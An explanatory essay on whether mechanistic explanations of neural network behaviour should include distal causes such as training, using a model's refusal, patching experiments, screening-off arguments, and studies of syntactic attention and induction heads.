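# Proximate and distal causes in mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour

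## The causes of a model's output, from training data to the final layer

A proximate cause acts on an outcome with few or no steps in between, while a distal cause acts on it only through a chain of later causes. Lawyers and biologists have long used versions of this distinction. It also applies to artificial neural networks, whose outputs depend both on the text a user typed a second ago and on training that ended months earlier. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by studying its internal computation, and they have worked mostly on proximate causes. They disagree about whether their explanations should also include distal causes.

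### One refusal, five causes

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic chloramine gas when mixed. Five people might each give a different cause for the refusal. A user points to the word "ammonia", since the model writes the advertisement when asked about bleach alone. An interpretability researcher points to an internal direction, a pattern of values inside the network that appears when a request is harmful. An engineer points to the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. A member of the safety team points to the fine-tuning stage in which Anthropic trained the model to refuse. A colleague who assembles training text points to the pages about poisonous gases, because the model could not have connected the two chemicals with danger without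 them.

All five can be right at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of the example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph of the refusal, which maps how internal features influenced one another and the output. They worked backwards from the word "I", which usually begins Claude's refusals. Some of the features they found respond to particular dangers and mostly activate on text of the kind used in pretraining. These feed into broader "harmful request" features, which typically activate in conversations between a human and an assistant. When the team extracted features using pretraining text alone, very few had to do with refusal. They therefore hypothesised that pretraining teaches the model many separate categories of harm, and fine-tuning then connects those categories to a general refusal. The evidence is suggestive at best, because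 the graphs describe an approximation of the network and the team found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Refusal probably involves several internal directions, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for the 11 categories of refusal it compares. Refusal can also arise before fine-tuning. Versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 without chat training also refuse some requests. A comment under the LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* points out that neither model family was trained on unfiltered web text, and that the pretraining data for the later Qwen2 included instruction data and text generated by Qwen 1.5. A refusal in one model may therefore be partly caused by the outputs of an earlier one.

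### From data to output

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are fixed by the end of training. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a prompt, so they change from one prompt to the next. Most current language models are transformers, which compute in layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a block called a multi-layer perceptron processes the information at each position separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream, a running sum at each position, and adds its result to it. After the final layer, the network turns that sum into probabilities. In the bleach case, an attention head might carry information about "bleach" forward to the position of "ammonia", where a later multi-layer perceptron could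 combine the two. A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on, and a circuit is a set of connected components that carries out some behaviour.

Training usually sets the weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them again so that the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts them according to scores for the model's own answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

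A causal graph sets all this out as variables joined by arrows. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a variable is a parent of another if an arrow runs straight from the one to the other, and an ancestor if a chain of arrows connects them. Four variables feed the weights $W$: the training data $D$, the objective $L$ (the quantity that training tries to improve), the random seed $s$ that settles the starting weights and other chance choices, and the order $o$ in which the examples arrive. The weights and the prompt $x$ then produce the activations $a$, layer by layer, and the last activations produce the output $y$:

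$W = T(D, L, s, o)$

$a_1 = f_1(x, W)$, then $a_2 = f_2(a_1, W)$, and so on up to the final layer $n$

$y = g(a_n, W)$

Here $T$ stands for the whole training procedure, $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the computations in the first two layers, and $g$ for the step that turns the final activations into probabilities. The weights appear in every line, so they are a parent of every layer's activations and of the output. The data appear only in the first line, so they are an ancestor of the output and affect it only through the weights. If training has two stages, pretraining produces a checkpoint $W_1$ and fine-tuning turns it into $W_2$, so the pretraining text is one step further back than the fine-tuning examples. If the final weights are held fixed, changing the data does not change the output, and the weights are said to screen off the data from the output.

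Interpretability researchers usually draw a smaller graph. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's computation as the full causal graph from input to output, and its components as mediators, the intermediate causes that pass an effect along. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise treats the input as a variable set from outside the system, and the activations and outputs as variables that the system determines. The weights are part of the equations relating these variables, not variables themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar example, a model of a gas grill with variables for the gas knob, the igniter and the flame but none for oxygen. The flame needs oxygen, but the model leaves it out on the assumption that there is enough. Interpretability graphs also take the weights, and the training that produced them, as given.

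Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied the part of the graph that this leaves out. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, they estimated how simple statistics of the training text, such as how often two terms occur together, affect a model's factual predictions. They used observational data, without retraining, and found that the counts have an effect.

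*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports experiments on models that were deliberately trained to have quirks and matched for how strongly they showed them in their behaviour. Changing the training objective, or the pipeline that generated the training data, still substantially changed how well interpretability methods worked on the models. Differences in training can therefore make two networks differ internally even when they show the same behaviour equally strongly.

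### What an intervention does

An arrow in a causal graph is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed a variable. Intervening on a variable means setting its value by overriding whatever normally determines it, while leaving every other equation in the system unchanged. For example, someone could intervene on the grill's flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it. The meat would cook differently, but the gas knob would not move, because an intervention only affects what is downstream of it.

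Networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well, since a researcher can set any activation to any value and run the same prompt again. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". They then suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model's output changed to "Sacramento". The prompt had not changed, so the result supports the claim that the answer depends on an intermediate step representing the state. Replacing activations with ones from another prompt is called activation patching. Ablation instead removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value.

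Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure of such an experiment, the indirect effect:

$IE = m(x | z = z_1) - m(x | do(z = z_2))$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the first token of a refusal. The component $z$ has the value $z_1$ when the network processes prompt $x$ without intervention, and $do(z = z_2)$ means that the researcher forces it to $z_2$. The bigger the difference, the more the output depends on that component. *The Hydra Effect* distinguishes the total effect of an intervention, which includes changes that spread through all later layers, from the direct effect, which includes only what travels straight from the component to the output.

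The definition does not restrict interventions to activations. *Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same notation to define the effect of pretraining data as the difference between predictions under $do(P = p)$, where the model undergoes standard pretraining and then fine-tuning, and under $do(P = 0)$, where the same fine-tuning is applied to randomly initialised weights. A model that has skipped pretraining will differ from a normal one in almost everything, so this difference is little help in identifying which texts mattered for which output. Finer comparisons are possible in principle, but each may require another training run, while patching an activation takes only another pass through the network.

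### Near, necessary and worth citing

Whether a cause is proximate or distal depends on the outcome being explained and on the variables in the causal graph. Suppose a ship's autopilot uses inaccurate data and steers the ship into a rock. The collision makes a hole in the hull, water enters, and the ship sinks. In a graph that runs from the autopilot to the collision, the hole and the sinking, the hole is the proximate cause of the sinking and the collision is a distal cause. If an insurer records only collisions and losses, its graph omits the hole, and the collision becomes the proximate cause of the sinking. The collision is also the proximate cause if the outcome being explained is the hole.

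Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines causation relative to a causal model, so whether one event caused another can depend on which of two closely related models is used. The "harmful request" features are therefore a proximate cause of the refusal in a graph that gives them a single node next to the output, but a more distant cause in a graph that includes every later layer. The position of pretraining varies less, because it comes before the final weights in any graph that includes them.

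A cause's nearness to an outcome is different from its necessity, though the two are easy to confuse. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* opens with the example of a president shot by an assassin. The shot was necessary for his death, but so was his mother's birth, which nobody would call the cause. A nearby cause can also be unnecessary. When a researcher ablates a component close to the output, later components sometimes compensate and the output barely changes.

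A cause can be near to an output and necessary for it without belonging in a good answer to the question somebody has asked. The last step of a transformer, which turns the residual stream into probabilities, is both near to the refusal and necessary for it. But it is just as near to the cheerful advertisement for bleach alone, so it is a poor explanation of why the model refused. An inquiry into the shipwreck, however, should cover the autopilot, no matter how many steps back it lies. Lawyers use "proximate" in a different sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they distinguish "causes-in-fact", the causally relevant conditions, from a "proximate cause" requirement, which limits who is responsible. From here on, "proximate" refers only to position in a graph.

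Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite psychological work claiming that people explain an outcome using only the mechanisms closest to it, because a complete causal account would be too long to be useful. This is plausible for everyday talk but less so for accident inquiries. They argue that researchers who study networks don't have this restriction, since they can intervene wherever they like. Researchers can instead shorten an explanation by abstraction, replacing a detailed causal model with a coarser one that is still faithful to it.

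### What mechanistic interpretability sets out to explain

Some uses of the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" cover any inspection of a model's insides. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a narrow technical definition: research that discovers causal mechanisms explaining all or part of the change from a network's input to its output, at the level of the intermediate representations. Their example is the induction head. Given the sequence "ABABA", certain attention heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to what came after it, which lets the model predict "B". The definition excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and studies that only correlate activations with behaviour. Some researchers want a still narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would then be only a fragment of an explanation, because an account of them does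 not explain how the model recognised the repeating pattern.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also ask for completeness, meaning that a causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. Such a chain can begin anywhere, so continuity alone does not determine whether the first link should be the prompt or the pretraining text. Their definition also requires explanations to be "model-level", meaning that they concern the network itself, apart from any software around it. This requirement specifies which object to explain, but not how far back in its history the explanation should go.

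The newest large survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), requires mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening. In their view, training data attribution, which credits an output to particular training examples, fails these criteria because many of its methods ignore the computation in between. Yet the survey also covers how mechanisms form during training, and describes research that studies the learning trajectory instead of a fixed checkpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues for such research, distinguishes why a model did something on a given input from why it developed the behaviour at all.

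We can ask both questions about the bleach refusal, and answering one may not answer the other. We therefore have to decide whether a mechanistic explanation of an output should include distal causes such as pretraining, or start from the finished weights and take the rest for granted. If we include distal causes, we also need a way to distinguish a cause from a background condition, which is something the outcome needs but that is the same in all the cases being compared. The refusal depended on the pretraining text, but it also depended on the data centre's electricity supply and the invention of writing, which nobody proposes to include in a mechanistic explanation.

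## The view that explanation stops at the trained model

Many interpretability researchers treat the trained network as their whole subject. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook urge them to uncover the functional organisation of trained AI systems, meaning how a system's parts work together to produce its behaviour. They focus on the structure a network acquires during training, rather than the architecture programmers specify beforehand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the field's aim as explaining how trained networks work. Training made these networks, much as evolution made the heart, but an account of how a heart pumps blood can begin with the heart as it is. Neither paper argues that training must be left out, so the case for leaving it out must draw on several sources.

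Kästner and Crook use CLIP to show how much such an account can achieve. CLIP is an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied which picture on the internet. Researchers found that it classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness. Inside the network, researchers found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The explanation refers to parts of the finished network and doesn't mention any particular training picture.

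### Training acts only through the weights

The formal argument for this view starts from the causal graph of a language model, in which the training history determines the weights $W$, and the weights and the prompt $x$ determine everything after that. If we substitute each layer's equation into the next, the activations drop out and one equation remains:

$y = F(x, W)$

Here $F$ is the whole computation, from the first layer to the next-token probabilities $y$. The training history does not appear in $F$, so it can change $y$ only by changing $W$. Let $H$ stand for that history. The probability of a particular next token $t$ is one of the entries in $y$. For a checkpoint with weights $w$, it follows that

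$P(t | x, W = w, H = h) = P(t | x, W = w)$

for every history $h$ that could have produced $w$. The only further assumption is that the random draw that picks a token from $y$ does not itself depend on the training history.

Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies its input by a single weight, $w$, and training picks the value of $w$ that best fits the examples. One developer trains it to turn 1 into 2, and another trains it to turn 3 into 6. Both end up with $w = 2$, and both networks turn 5 into 10. Someone who already knows the weight can't predict the outputs any better by learning which example produced it.

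However, the probabilities alone don't show that the weights have priority. If training is deterministic, a complete record of it determines the weights, so someone with the record would learn nothing more from seeing the weights either. The difference appears only when we intervene, because editing the weights can change the output whatever the training history was, while changing the history and holding the weights fixed leaves the output the same.

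The argument also needs a premise connecting screening off with explanation. In his work on evolution, the philosopher Robert Brandon suggested that an event in a causal chain is a better explanation than the events it screens off. He also used screening off to express the idea that natural selection acts directly on an organism's phenotype, its observable traits, and only indirectly on its genes. Once we fix the traits, differences in the genes have no further effect on how well the organism reproduces. *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992) critically evaluates these proposals, and Hitchcock (1997) argues in *Screening-off and Visibility to Selection* that Brandon's use of screening off fails to show that selection acts on organisms. The premise is therefore disputed even in the field it comes from.

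### Where a mechanism begins

Philosophers who study mechanisms provide a separate reason to start from the weights. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from set-up conditions to termination conditions. A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between the two. One of the paper's examples is depolarisation, in which the inside of a nerve cell becomes less negatively charged. At the start, sodium concentrations differ between the inside and outside of the cell, and a channel protein in the membrane is closed. An electrical change spreading along the cell repels the positively charged parts of the protein, which rotate and open a pore. Other parts of the protein then bend into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow into the cell,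 and the resulting change in voltage is the termination condition.

Machamer and colleagues grant that set-up conditions may result from earlier processes, but scientists usually idealise them as a static time slice and begin the description there. Most features of the set-up are parts of the mechanism rather than inputs to it. For example, the shape of the channel protein is in place before the signal arrives and determines what happens next.

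Trained weights fit this description well, since they are in place before the prompt arrives and take part in every step of processing it. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the scheme to an image classifier. The set-up includes initialising the model's parameters. An image then passes through the layers, and the mechanism terminates when the last function produces a probability for each class. In the bleach refusal, the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku would be part of the set-up, and the probability of the refusal's first word would be the termination condition. The description would leave out earlier processes such as Anthropic's fine-tuning.

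Ayonrinde and Jaburi set the endpoints more firmly. They define explanations in mechanistic interpretability as model-level, ontic, falsifiable and free of gaps in the causal chain. An ontic explanation refers to real entities, so a push from the aether can't explain why a pen fell off a desk. They also want an explanation to be faithful at every stage, meaning that the values it gives for each layer should closely match the network's activations there. Researchers can apply this test to the chain from the network's input to its output, but not to a claim about pretraining, which doesn't give a value for any layer.

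This definition supports the view less than it seems to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer it to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other kinds of research, and they say that work outside it is no less valuable. They also describe the field's focus on the model as historically contingent. The definition describes where the field has drawn its boundary, but we would need a further argument to show that the boundary belongs there.

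### The regress and the missing records

Defenders of the view can reply that an explanation has to stop somewhere, because one that had to include every earlier cause would never be complete. The refusal depended on the training that produced the weights, on the millions of writers who produced the training text, and on chips from a factory that needed sand, electricity and investors. The weights seem a natural place to stop, because training affects the model's behaviour only through them and they are a finite list of numbers that a researcher can copy.

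The regress shows that explanations have to stop somewhere, but not that they should stop at the weights. We could just as well stop at the fine-tuning examples or the pretraining text if we had a rule that included those and excluded the factory.

The chips also complicate the argument because, unlike the factory, they are working while the network runs. Starting an explanation at the trained weights therefore doesn't exclude them as earlier causes. Researchers leave the chips out because they aren't trying to describe the network at the level of transistors. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out", which means that researchers in a field stop at the components they regard as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go down to the quantum level to explain a chemical bond. But bottoming out is about how small the parts of an explanation should be, so it doesn't justify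 ignoring earlier events such as training.

A more practical argument is that researchers often can't see how a model was made, for example when a developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data private. Anyone with the weights can still study the model and check other people's results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, reproduce experiments perfectly and intervene at any point in the computation, which scientists studying nature can rarely do.

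This is a good reason to study finished networks, but a weak reason to think that a complete explanation ends with them. An engineer can find out which of a lift's cables snapped and how the load then shifted without seeing the maintenance log, but might need the log to learn why the cable was so worn.

### Screening off would exclude the circuit too

The formal argument has a more serious problem, which is that the weights are not the only thing that screens off what came before. The last step of the computation is $y = g(a_n, W)$, where $a_n$ is the state of the residual stream after the final layer, at the position where the model predicts the next token. If we fix this state along with the weights, the same reasoning gives

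$P(t | a_n, W, a_1, ..., a_{n-1}, x) = P(t | a_n, W)$

Neither the earlier layers nor the prompt now makes any further difference to the output. If screening off is enough to exclude pretraining from the explanation, it also excludes the circuit that interpretability researchers are trying to find.

In the Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the model's answer by changing later activations, including the final state of the residual stream. If the team had held that final state at its original value, the model would still have answered "Austin". A rule that discards any cause screened off by a later one would therefore exclude the Texas features. It would leave only the statement that the model answered "Austin" because its final state favoured "Austin", which is hardly an explanation. In any causal chain where each step acts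 only through the next, later causes screen off earlier ones, so the rule would keep only the last link.

A defender might reply that the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next while the residual stream changes, so it is natural to hold the weights fixed and study how the residual stream reaches its final state. This fairly describes how researchers work, but it is no longer an argument from screening off. It depends on having already chosen the finished network as the system to study. Someone studying training would choose differently, because the weights change during training.

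### Choosing the system

Set-up conditions offer a principled way to make that decision. On Machamer and colleagues' account, the final state of the residual stream is an intermediate stage of the mechanism, and a complete description must include intermediate stages even if later ones screen off earlier ones. The weights belong to the set-up, where the description begins. The defender can therefore keep the circuit and leave out pretraining without applying a double standard.

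But where the set-up lies depends on what we want to explain. One reason Machamer and colleagues give for treating a state as the end of a mechanism is that it is what we set out to understand. If we want to understand a particular refusal, the mechanism runs from the weights and the prompt to the output. If we want to understand how the model came to refuse such requests, the mechanism starts with an earlier checkpoint and ends with the final weights. Rabiza's own account includes activities that take place during training, such as error minimisation and back-propagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error. The final weights can therefore be the termination condition of one mechanism and the set-up condition of another.

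Nerve cells are a similar case. The sodium channel is a protein, and Machamer and colleagues treat protein synthesis as a mechanism in its own right. They also reproduce a textbook diagram of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, that shows both the rapid steps of signalling and slower ones, such as the insertion of channel proteins into the membrane. A biologist could take the channels for granted when explaining a single signal, but not when explaining why a cell has too few of them.

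The appeal to set-up conditions therefore works if the question is how a given network turns a given prompt into an output. It does not show that every mechanistic explanation must begin with the trained weights, and some researchers think the choice of which causes to include should depend on the question being asked.

### A complete trace can explain very little

Even if we accept that explanation stops at the trained model, a complete explanation of the model's behaviour can be of little use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the "straightforward explanation" of an output, which traces the network's entire computation on a given input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output. It seems to satisfy their definition because it concerns the model itself, has no gaps and can be checked by anyone. But a trace of a large language model would contain billions of multiplications,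 and they acknowledge that such explanations are typically neither concise nor illuminating.

The problem already appears in a network small enough to write out. Suppose a network takes three numbers and has two hidden units, $u$ and $v$:

$u = 2x_1 + x_2$

$v = -x_1$

$y = u + v + x_3$

If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, then $u$ is 7, $v$ is −2 and the output is 9. This full trace proves that the output is 9, but we can't learn from it alone that the network adds up its inputs, or that the two hidden units together carry the sum of the first two. We see this only when we notice that $u + v$ always equals $x_1 + x_2$.

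To be useful, then, an explanation has to leave things out. Keeping only the closest causes, the everyday habit for which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Lombrozo (2006), would leave us with the last line, $7 - 2 + 4 = 9$, and no idea where the 7 and the −2 came from. Causal abstraction, the alternative they recommend, lets a single variable in a simpler model stand for several variables in the original. The simpler model is faithful if intervening on it has the same effect as making the corresponding intervention on the original. A simpler model of our network is:

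$S = x_1 + x_2$

$y = S + x_3$

The subtotal $S$ stands for the two hidden units together. To test this, we can run the network on a second set of inputs, 1, 1 and 7, which makes $u$ equal to 3 and $v$ equal to −1. We then patch these two values into the first run, where $x_3$ is still 4, and the network outputs $3 - 1 + 4 = 6$. In the simpler model, the second set of inputs gives a subtotal of 2, and setting $S$ to 2 in the first run also gives 6. Any other pair that adds up to 2, such as 10 and −8, would give the same output. The simpler model can ignore the separate values of $u$ and $v$ because only their sum affects the output.

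Suppose someone claims that the hidden units carry the sum of the last two inputs, and that the network adds the first input afterwards. This account gives the right answer for every set of inputs, so we can't refute it by comparing inputs with outputs, but we can refute it by patching. The last two numbers in the second set add up to 8, so the account predicts that the patched network will output $2 + 8 = 10$, but it outputs 6. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that the account is behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the network, but not explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate steps are different.

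Large networks are much harder to simplify, and there may be several good ways to do it. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into features, find more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. They think the best level of description depends largely on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that what counts as a good explanation depends on its intended use. If a researcher's goals can determine how much detail about the network an explanation includes, they should presumably also affect how far back it goes.

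Causal abstraction also makes long causal chains less of a problem, because we can simplify a chain without cutting off its beginning. A single variable could record whether the fine-tuning data included examples of refusal, however many thousands there were. To intervene on that variable, we would train the model again without those examples. This takes far more compute than patching two hidden units, but researchers have run experiments of this kind on smaller models.

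## The view that explanation must include training

Naomi Saphra, a co-author of *Mechanistic?*, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers can easily misread a finished network if they ignore how it developed. The essay begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was offering it Christian hospitality. Darwin's work on such brood parasites suggested that the host was being tricked. Watching the host feed the chick couldn't show which explanation was right, because a generous host and a deceived one would behave the same way.

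Saphra uses "interpretability creationism" to mean studying a network's final state while ignoring its evolution during training. She worries that a finished network may contain structures that do nothing useful. Some could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, meaning they had a function early in training and later lost it. Others could be side effects that never had a function. If such a structure looks meaningful, researchers may build an explanation around something the network doesn't use.

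Leftover components are plausible because language models change so much during training. Early on, they resemble n-gram models, which predict a word from how often short sequences of words appear in a body of text. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a study of small language models by Tyler Chang and colleagues. Around step 1,000 of training, the models' predictions were most similar to simple word frequencies. Their similarity to n-gram models of two, three, four and five words then peaked in that order. A component that formed to track pairs of words might survive long after the network has learned better ways to predict.

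### Why ablation may not settle the matter

The obvious way to check whether a network uses a structure is to ablate it. Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, argues that this can mislead in both directions. A structure may have lost its function but become entangled with other parts of the network, so that removing it does damage anyway. Suppose a network computes

$y = x + a + b$

where $a$ is always 5 and $b$ is always −5. The two components cancel, so the output is always $x$. If a researcher ablates $a$ by setting it to 0, the output is wrong by 5, and $a$ looks essential. But a network with neither component would work just as well.

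The opposite mistake is to dismiss a structure because ablating it now has no effect. Webbing that helps an animal glide may be a necessary step towards wings. A network may likewise have needed a structure to reach its final solution, even if it no longer uses that structure. The Gradient essay adds that an intervention can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, and the network may then behave erratically even if it does not normally rely on the altered part.

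Ablating $a$ and $b$ together in the finished network would reveal that they cancel, but a large network has far too many combinations of components to try them all. Training checkpoints could narrow the search, for example by showing that $b$ appeared soon after $a$ and grew at the same rate.

Even a flawless ablation is evidence about only one network. Saphra calls this kind of evidence "instance-level", because it concerns how one trained model behaves on particular inputs. Another network, trained in the same way from a different random seed, may perform the same task by a different mechanism.

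Comparing several finished networks helps but can also mislead, as Saphra found in her own work. Her co-authors had repeatedly trained text classifiers with different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into distinct clusters. The team suspected that fine-tuning runs were getting trapped in different regions of weight space, which would explain why some models generalised better than others. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other, so the team looked at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

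In the essay, Saphra accepts that researchers can establish some simple claims from a finished model, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions, which passively observing training can't replace. She asks only that researchers repeat their analysis on several earlier checkpoints. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she goes further. She says that most researchers try to find out how a model works, while she tries to find out why it works that way, and that nobody can answer her question without understanding the model's origins.

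### Evidence and explanation

Training history could matter as evidence for an explanation or as part of the explanation itself. Suppose a car starts to rattle the day after a garage fits a new exhaust. A mechanic who knows this will check the exhaust first, and may find a loose clamp. The date helped the mechanic find the clamp, but the loose clamp would explain the rattle whenever it had started. If the owner then asks why the clamp is loose, the answer has to mention the garage.

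Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between using training as a tool for analysing a model and treating it as the thing to explain. We can tell which role training plays by imagining two networks with identical weights from different training runs, like the two small networks that both ended with a weight of 2. They compute the same thing, so any claim about how the network turns a prompt into an output is true of both or of neither. Training records can serve only as evidence for such a claim. But "this neuron is left over from early training" could be true of one network and false of the other, so it is partly a claim about training. Someone who calls a neuron vestigial makes both kinds of claim, because the word means that the neuron has no use now but had one earlier.

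*Position*, which Saphra wrote with Stella Biderman and others, makes the stronger case that training belongs in the explanation. It argues that most mechanistic interpretability research neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds, namely the training that produced them. Explaining why a model gave a certain output is useful, for example to companies that must comply with regulations, but *Position* considers such explanations scientifically limited. An account of a training process can apply to every model the process produces, rather than only to the weights of one finished model.

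The advantage of generality is a reason to study many models, which researchers could do without looking at any training checkpoints. Li and colleagues (2025), whom *Position* cites with approval, trained hundreds of small models and correlated their attention patterns with their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. An explanation of one refusal can also be correct without covering other models.

*Position* replies to four alternative views. The first is that AI needs no deeper theory as long as experiments and fixes keep improving the systems. *Position* answers that without a theory, developers can't anticipate failures, and that success at one scale is a poor guide to the next. Others think that networks are too complex for theory, or that training is too random. *Position* points to scaling laws, which predict a model's average error from its size and the amount of computing used to train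 it, and notes that genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes. A newer view is that AI systems should do the research themselves, even if humans can't follow it. *Position* objects that this would give us better models whose failures we still don't understand. Finally, some safety researchers say that they can't wait for a theory when companies are already deploying models. *Position* agrees that quick fixes are often necessary, but argues that habitually relying on them is why problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, keep recurring.

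These replies make a good case for studying training, but someone could accept all of them and still think that an explanation of a particular output should start from the finished weights. *Position* doesn't really answer this view, because it isn't one of the four alternative views. The success of scaling laws doesn't help either because, as *Position* itself says, researchers can predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without understanding what drives it. The case for including training in explanations therefore depends more on what experiments have found.

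### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in image classifiers activate strongly only for one class of image, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that these selective neurons harmed performance, although it is natural to assume that the network needs them to recognise that class. As Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine, a network does better if researchers prevent these neurons from developing during training.

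The experiment compares networks with different training, so it doesn't show what the selective neurons do in an ordinary finished network. Someone who learned to type with two fingers might have been faster if they had learned with ten, but they still depend on those two fingers and would type more slowly if they hurt one. A network could likewise depend on selective neurons even though it would have done better if it had never developed them.

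Ranadive and colleagues (2023) later traced the neurons to early training, and *Position* describes them as a vestigial remnant of that period. Even a detailed description of what these neurons do now does not explain why a network has neurons that hurt its performance. The explanation has to include what happened early in training.

### Attention that follows grammar

Masked language models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in particular grammatical relations. When the model fills in "builds" in a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head attends most strongly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Saphra calls this syntactic attention structure. Two groups discovered it in 2019. Clark and colleagues found that the heads' attention matched the grammatical structure of sentences, and Voita and colleagues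 found that removing these heads damaged performance more than removing others.

This looks like good evidence that the model uses the structure. But Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues then compared 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds. They found no significant correlation between how closely a model's attention matched the grammar and either its prediction error or its score on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge. Saphra suggests that the random differences between the models may have been too small to reveal an effect.

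The team also retrained BERT with three seeds and followed its development. About 20,000 steps into training, the structure appeared abruptly and the prediction error dropped steeply. Once the structure reached its peak, the BLiMP score jumped. To test whether one change caused the other, the team intervened on training. When they promoted the structure, both it and the jump in grammatical ability came earlier. When they suppressed it, the structure never appeared suddenly, and Saphra reports that the model's grammar remained poor throughout training. Barez and colleagues describe a weaker effect, a delay in acquiring grammar.

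These experiments are good evidence that the structure helps a model acquire grammar, but they are less informative about whether the finished model still uses it. Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training would leave the model with poor grammar even if the model needed it only while learning. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could let the structure form, suppress it late in training and give the model time to adapt. If its grammar then recovered, the structure would have been needed only for learning.

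The experiment therefore supports including training in an explanation of how the model learned grammar. The earlier results from removing heads are more direct evidence of why the finished model prefers "builds" to "build" in a particular sentence, despite Saphra's doubts about them. The team also found that briefly suppressing the structure at the start of training improved the model's word prediction, so delaying a structure may improve a model even when that structure helps it learn.

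### The rise and decline of induction heads

Induction heads work on ordinary text as well as on sequences such as "ABABA". Suppose an article mentions "Priya Raman" and later mentions "Priya" again, and each name is a single token. In an early layer, an attention head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the position of "Raman" carries the information that the previous word was "Priya". When the model reaches the second "Priya", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position of "Raman", because the word before it was "Priya", and makes "Raman" a more likely prediction.

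Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form suddenly. Barez and colleagues give the window as roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Before it, the models based their predictions on how frequent each token was and gained nothing from an earlier appearance of the same sequence. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from a long context with the score

$L_{500} - L_{50}$

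where $L_{500}$ is the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text and $L_{50}$ is its error at the 50th. If the error falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. The score changed abruptly in the same window in which induction heads formed, while the overall training curve showed only a small bump.

The matching timing could still be a coincidence, so the team changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An induction head normally needs two layers because it relies on information that an earlier head has moved. The team built this first step into the attention computation, so one layer was enough. One-layer models then learned to benefit from context in a way they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the sudden improvement came earlier.

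Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model can show that the model needs the head now, but not that the formation of induction heads caused the ability to develop. Only the claim about formation is partly about training, according to the test of two networks with identical weights.

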